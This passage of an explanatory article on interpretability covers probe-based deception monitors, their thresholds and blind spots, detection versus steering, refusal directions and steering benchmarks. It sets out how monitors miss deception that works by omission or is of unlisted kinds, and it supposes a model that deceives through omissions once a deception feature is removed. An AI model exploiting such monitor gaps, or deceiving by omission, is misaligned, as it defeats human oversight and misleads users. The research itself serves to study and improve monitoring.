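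The second check must also receive those cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to reduce the compute needed. The system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This helps when the probe is uncertain. But an output that leaves something out without stating anything false may get a very low score from a falsehood detector, and the system would then clear it without sending it to the language model. When a gap like this is known, the second check should run on every output where it matters, such as every contract summary.

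The owners also have to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of deception, at the threshold they use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Even allowing for chance in such a small sample, the monitor's true sensitivity at the 5% threshold was probably below 8%.

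They need to repeat these measurements whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to a model changed a probe's false-alarm rate but barely changed its AUROC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. But harmless prompts can't show whether the probe still catches each kind of deception. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained further for chat.

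The hardest requirement is knowing every kind of case the monitor misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs can reveal new kinds, but if one in 1,000 of those outputs is a missed case, people must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. An automatic detector of unfamiliar inputs would help, but current methods are unreliable even for images. In Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the best method for a vision transformer mistook an average of 26% of unfamiliar images for familiar ones when it correctly accepted 95% of familiar images. On the hardest collection, it mistook 84%.

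Developers can also estimate how well a monitor would catch a kind of deception nobody has listed. They can train it on all the known kinds except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat for each kind. If a monitor trained without any omissions catches only 20% of them, developers should expect it to do poorly on kinds they haven't thought of.

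## What a partial feature does to steering

Steering changes a model's behavior by changing its activations, usually by adding or removing a feature. If a developer removes a "deception" feature that responds only to outright falsehoods, the model may still deceive people in other ways.

### Adding and removing a direction

Let h be the activation vector at one layer and v a direction of length 1. To add the direction, researchers compute

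h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. To remove it, they compute

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The scalar product h·v is the amount of h that lies along v. Subtracting (h·v)v from h removes this part and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Later layers can write the same information back, so researchers often remove the direction at every layer.

Suppose a model represents a concept as 0.6 along one direction and 0.8 along a perpendicular one. The squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so removing the first direction leaves 64% of the squared length. A later layer that reads only the second direction still receives the full 0.8. A layer that reads both, weighted 0.6 and 0.8, gets a total of 0.64 instead of 1, which may still be enough to activate it. A researcher who checked only the first direction would find nothing and might conclude that the concept was gone.

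If the researcher adds only the first direction, only the layers that read it respond as though the concept were present. For sympathy, the first direction might encode warm wording, and the second direction might encode an understanding of what has gone wrong for the other person. The model would then write a warm reply that didn't address the person's problem.

A larger α doesn't solve this. Bringing the combined total up to 1 would require an α of 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is nearly three times the usual amount along the first direction and would still leave the second at zero. Stronger steering also does damage. In *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that models followed instructions less well as the strength increased, with every method they compared.

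### Why a good detector can be a poor control

A direction that detects a concept perfectly can be almost at right angles to the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a concept adds c to unit 1, and something unrelated, such as the length of the text, adds 10n to unit 1 and n to unit 2. Unit 1 is a poor detector by itself because n varies. But unit 1 minus ten times unit 2 gives c + 10n − 10n = c, which detects the concept without error. The angle between this detector's direction, (1, −10), and the concept's, (1, 0), is 84 degrees. Adding the detector's direction to the activations would mostly lower unit 2, which the concept doesn't affect.

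In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a gap between detection and steering in Gemma 2-2B. They asked the model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model often made up an answer anyway. One SAE feature responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't make the model decline to answer more often. Another direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real things, also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers.

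The direction that did make the model decline questions was 83 degrees from one of the directions that detected invented names. When the researchers turned that detecting direction 15 degrees towards the first, the model declined 60% of plausible-sounding invented questions, up from 13%.

A wide angle doesn't by itself show that steering will fail, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Even two of the directions that detected invented names were 83 degrees apart. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle can't predict whether a direction will steer, so researchers have to test the direction. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also reports that models use nearly separate sets of dimensions to detect a concept and to produce it.

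### Detecting a name and changing the answer

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured detection and control for the same features. GPT-2 small had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained a small SAE and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that responds strongly when that name is the answer and weakly when it is repeated.

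The ten most selective features all had an AUROC of 1.00 as detectors, and this didn't change when Munigety reworded the sentences. But removing a feature had less effect on the reworded sentences, as measured in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. In the original wording, removing a feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.89, out of a lead of about 3.7. In the new wording, it reduced the lead by 0.42. Munigety elsewhere gives the original effect as 0.67, which would make the decline 37% instead of 53%.

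The perfect detection score is also less impressive than it looks. None of the negative examples contained "Mary", so a feature that responded to the name anywhere in the sentence would also have scored 1.00.

Removing 15 features together left the model correct on 98% of sentences. Munigety takes this as a sign that the model has other ways to reach the answer. But each of the top ten features belongs to a different name, so removing all 15 may take away little more than one feature relevant to any given sentence. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), but ten features are too few to establish a trend.

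Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, got better control with the same model and task. They built features from labelled sentences. The feature for "Mary is the answer", for example, is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all sentences. They could change the name that the model represents as the answer by subtracting one feature and adding another. They then compared these edits with ones that used SAE features.

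Edits using some newer kinds of SAE, trained on sentences from the task, worked about as well as the supervised edits. One likely reason is that Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words, whereas Munigety removed features at a single layer. Editing several of the places where the model represents the name leaves it fewer other ways to produce the answer.

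### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. A direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could therefore represent either. To distinguish the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, 2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They found one direction that follows harmfulness and another that follows refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

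Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse more often, so the refusal rate doesn't show how they differ. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore makes the model refuse without making it judge the request harmful.

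The refusal direction may not even represent refusal in full. In the comments on a blog post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by encouraging words that models use when they refuse.

*HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five families of models. This separation may help explain a finding by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Models refused harmful requests about half as often in languages with little training text as in widely used ones, although a direction learned from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues conclude that these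 models often represent the harm but don't act on it. But they learned their "harmfulness" direction mainly from languages in which models refuse most harmful requests, and they read it at a point in the prompt where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track refusal. Their direction may therefore combine harmfulness with refusal.

Refusal also seems to need more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons, for lack of information and because the model can't do what the user asks. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of all kinds of request by a similar amount, but changed how the model worded its refusals. Removing the direction for one kind left some other kinds partly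 intact.

Both results can be true if the refusal directions partly overlap. Suppose each direction combines a part shared by all kinds of refusal with a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The shared part is then 0.71 times as long as the direction itself, so adding any direction adds much of the shared part. But removing one direction removes only 0.5², or 25%, of the squared length of a signal along another. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues found a core of SAE features common to many kinds of refusal and other features specific to a few. Their results for adding directions are less informative at high strengths, where the models refused nearly everything, including harmless requests.

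*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently. So a developer who strengthens or removes one direction labelled "refusal" can't assume that every kind of refusal will change in the same way.

### Steering benchmarks

*AxBench* compares detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For detection, each method has to distinguish text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. For steering, it has to make the model include the concept while answering an ordinary instruction. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

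| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than every other method in the table. Choosing an SAE feature for its detection score greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. A detector may not have needed to represent much of the concept to do well on the test, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

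Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrates SAEs, partly because it relies on existing labels for SAE features. They relabelled features using online forum posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". Some sets of relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

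This result shows that some SAE features steer well when matched to the right label. It doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a developer might choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum. *AxBench* doesn't test this either, because Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. The forum tags may also be easier concepts than those in *AxBench*, since prompting scored higher on them too.

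Another way to choose features is by their effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores each feature by how well its effect on the next word matches the words associated with it. Leaving out features with low scores improved steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour aren't the best ones for controlling it, and suggests adding related features that a concept may have split into. If each feature carries only part of the concept, combining them should help.

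Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on tasks that continue after the model's first response. In one, the model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask the user for missing information or do neither. With one steering method, Qwen3-8B made the right first decision 42% of the time, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But when the missing information or tool became available, the steered model followed through successfully in only 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model. With neither steering nor an extra prompt, the model scored 32% on first decisions and 13% on following through, so steering improved first decisions by 10 points but follow-through by only about 3.

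Steering for shorter reasoning had a similar problem. On mathematics questions, one method shortened Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning by 23% but lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%, while a prompt shortened the reasoning by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. Prompting also got models to follow simple rules, such as writing only in lowercase, 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering methods. Steering did slightly better than prompting on longer tasks with tools, but no method succeeded more than 10.5% of the time.

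Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage over steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting may also activate more of a concept. The prompt "answer briefly but correctly" can draw on everything the model has learned about doing so, whereas adding a direction supplies only the part of the concept that the direction represents.

### When a fragment is enough

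A fragment can completely control a behaviour if later layers use only that part of the concept. In the example with 0.6 and 0.8, suppose every later layer uses only the first direction. Removing that direction then eliminates the concept's effect on behaviour, although 64% of the concept's squared length remains. The remainder is unused, like some of the features in vision networks.

Galeone and colleagues found a case close to this. When Gemma 2-2B writes an answer in JSON, a data format that uses curly brackets, it normally puts three backticks first to mark the answer as code. The researchers subtracted the model's output weights for the backticks from those for an opening bracket. The resulting direction detected which of the two the model was about to write. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks from every answer, and all the answers were correct and in valid JSON. None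 of 100 random directions of the same size affected the backticks.

This direction contains very little information about JSON. It was enough because the model could already write the rest, so only its choice of the first symbol had to change. The questions were simple sums, so the experiment doesn't show that the same direction would work for complicated data.

### Measuring more than one consequence

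To find out whether a direction carries a whole concept, a researcher can list several things that should change with the concept and measure each of them. For harmfulness, these include whether the model refuses a request and whether it judges the request harmful. A useful scale compares the effect of steering with the difference that the concept normally makes:

share of the natural effect = (steered − unsteered) / (with the concept − without it)

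If steering along a direction produces 80% of the natural effect on one consequence and 5% on another, the direction probably represents only part of the concept, or the layers responsible for the second consequence depend on something else.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) made this kind of comparison for empathy. Probes could detect two parts of it, sharing a person's feelings and understanding their situation. Adding the direction for shared feelings to Qwen2.5-7B raised a classifier's score for emotional response by 0.29. The model's replies to emotional and neutral prompts normally differ by 1.10 on this score, so steering achieved about 26% of the natural effect. It achieved about 8% in the Llama model and about 4% in the Gemma model.

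In the Qwen and Llama models, adding this direction also lowered the score for understanding. This is consistent with the direction adding warm wording without the rest of empathy, but the measure is weak. The classifier couldn't reliably distinguish between two equally warm replies that differed only in how much understanding they showed. So when adding the direction for understanding changed nothing, Jisun treated the effect as unmeasurable rather than absent. Researchers should check that a measure can detect a natural difference before they interpret a steering result that shows no change.

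Researchers also need to compare a direction's effect with that of random directions of the same size, and to repeat the test with different wording, since Munigety's features lost much of their effect when the sentences changed. After removing a direction, they can train a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe still finds the concept, they then need to test whether the model uses the information that remains.

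For deception, the measurements should include omissions and misleading truths as well as false statements. Suppose removing a "deception" feature lowers the rate of false statements from 40% to 4%, while omissions rise from 20% to 50%. A test that counted only false statements would show a 90% improvement. But the model would be deceiving people about as often as before, mostly through omissions, which are harder to catch because they don't involve saying anything false.
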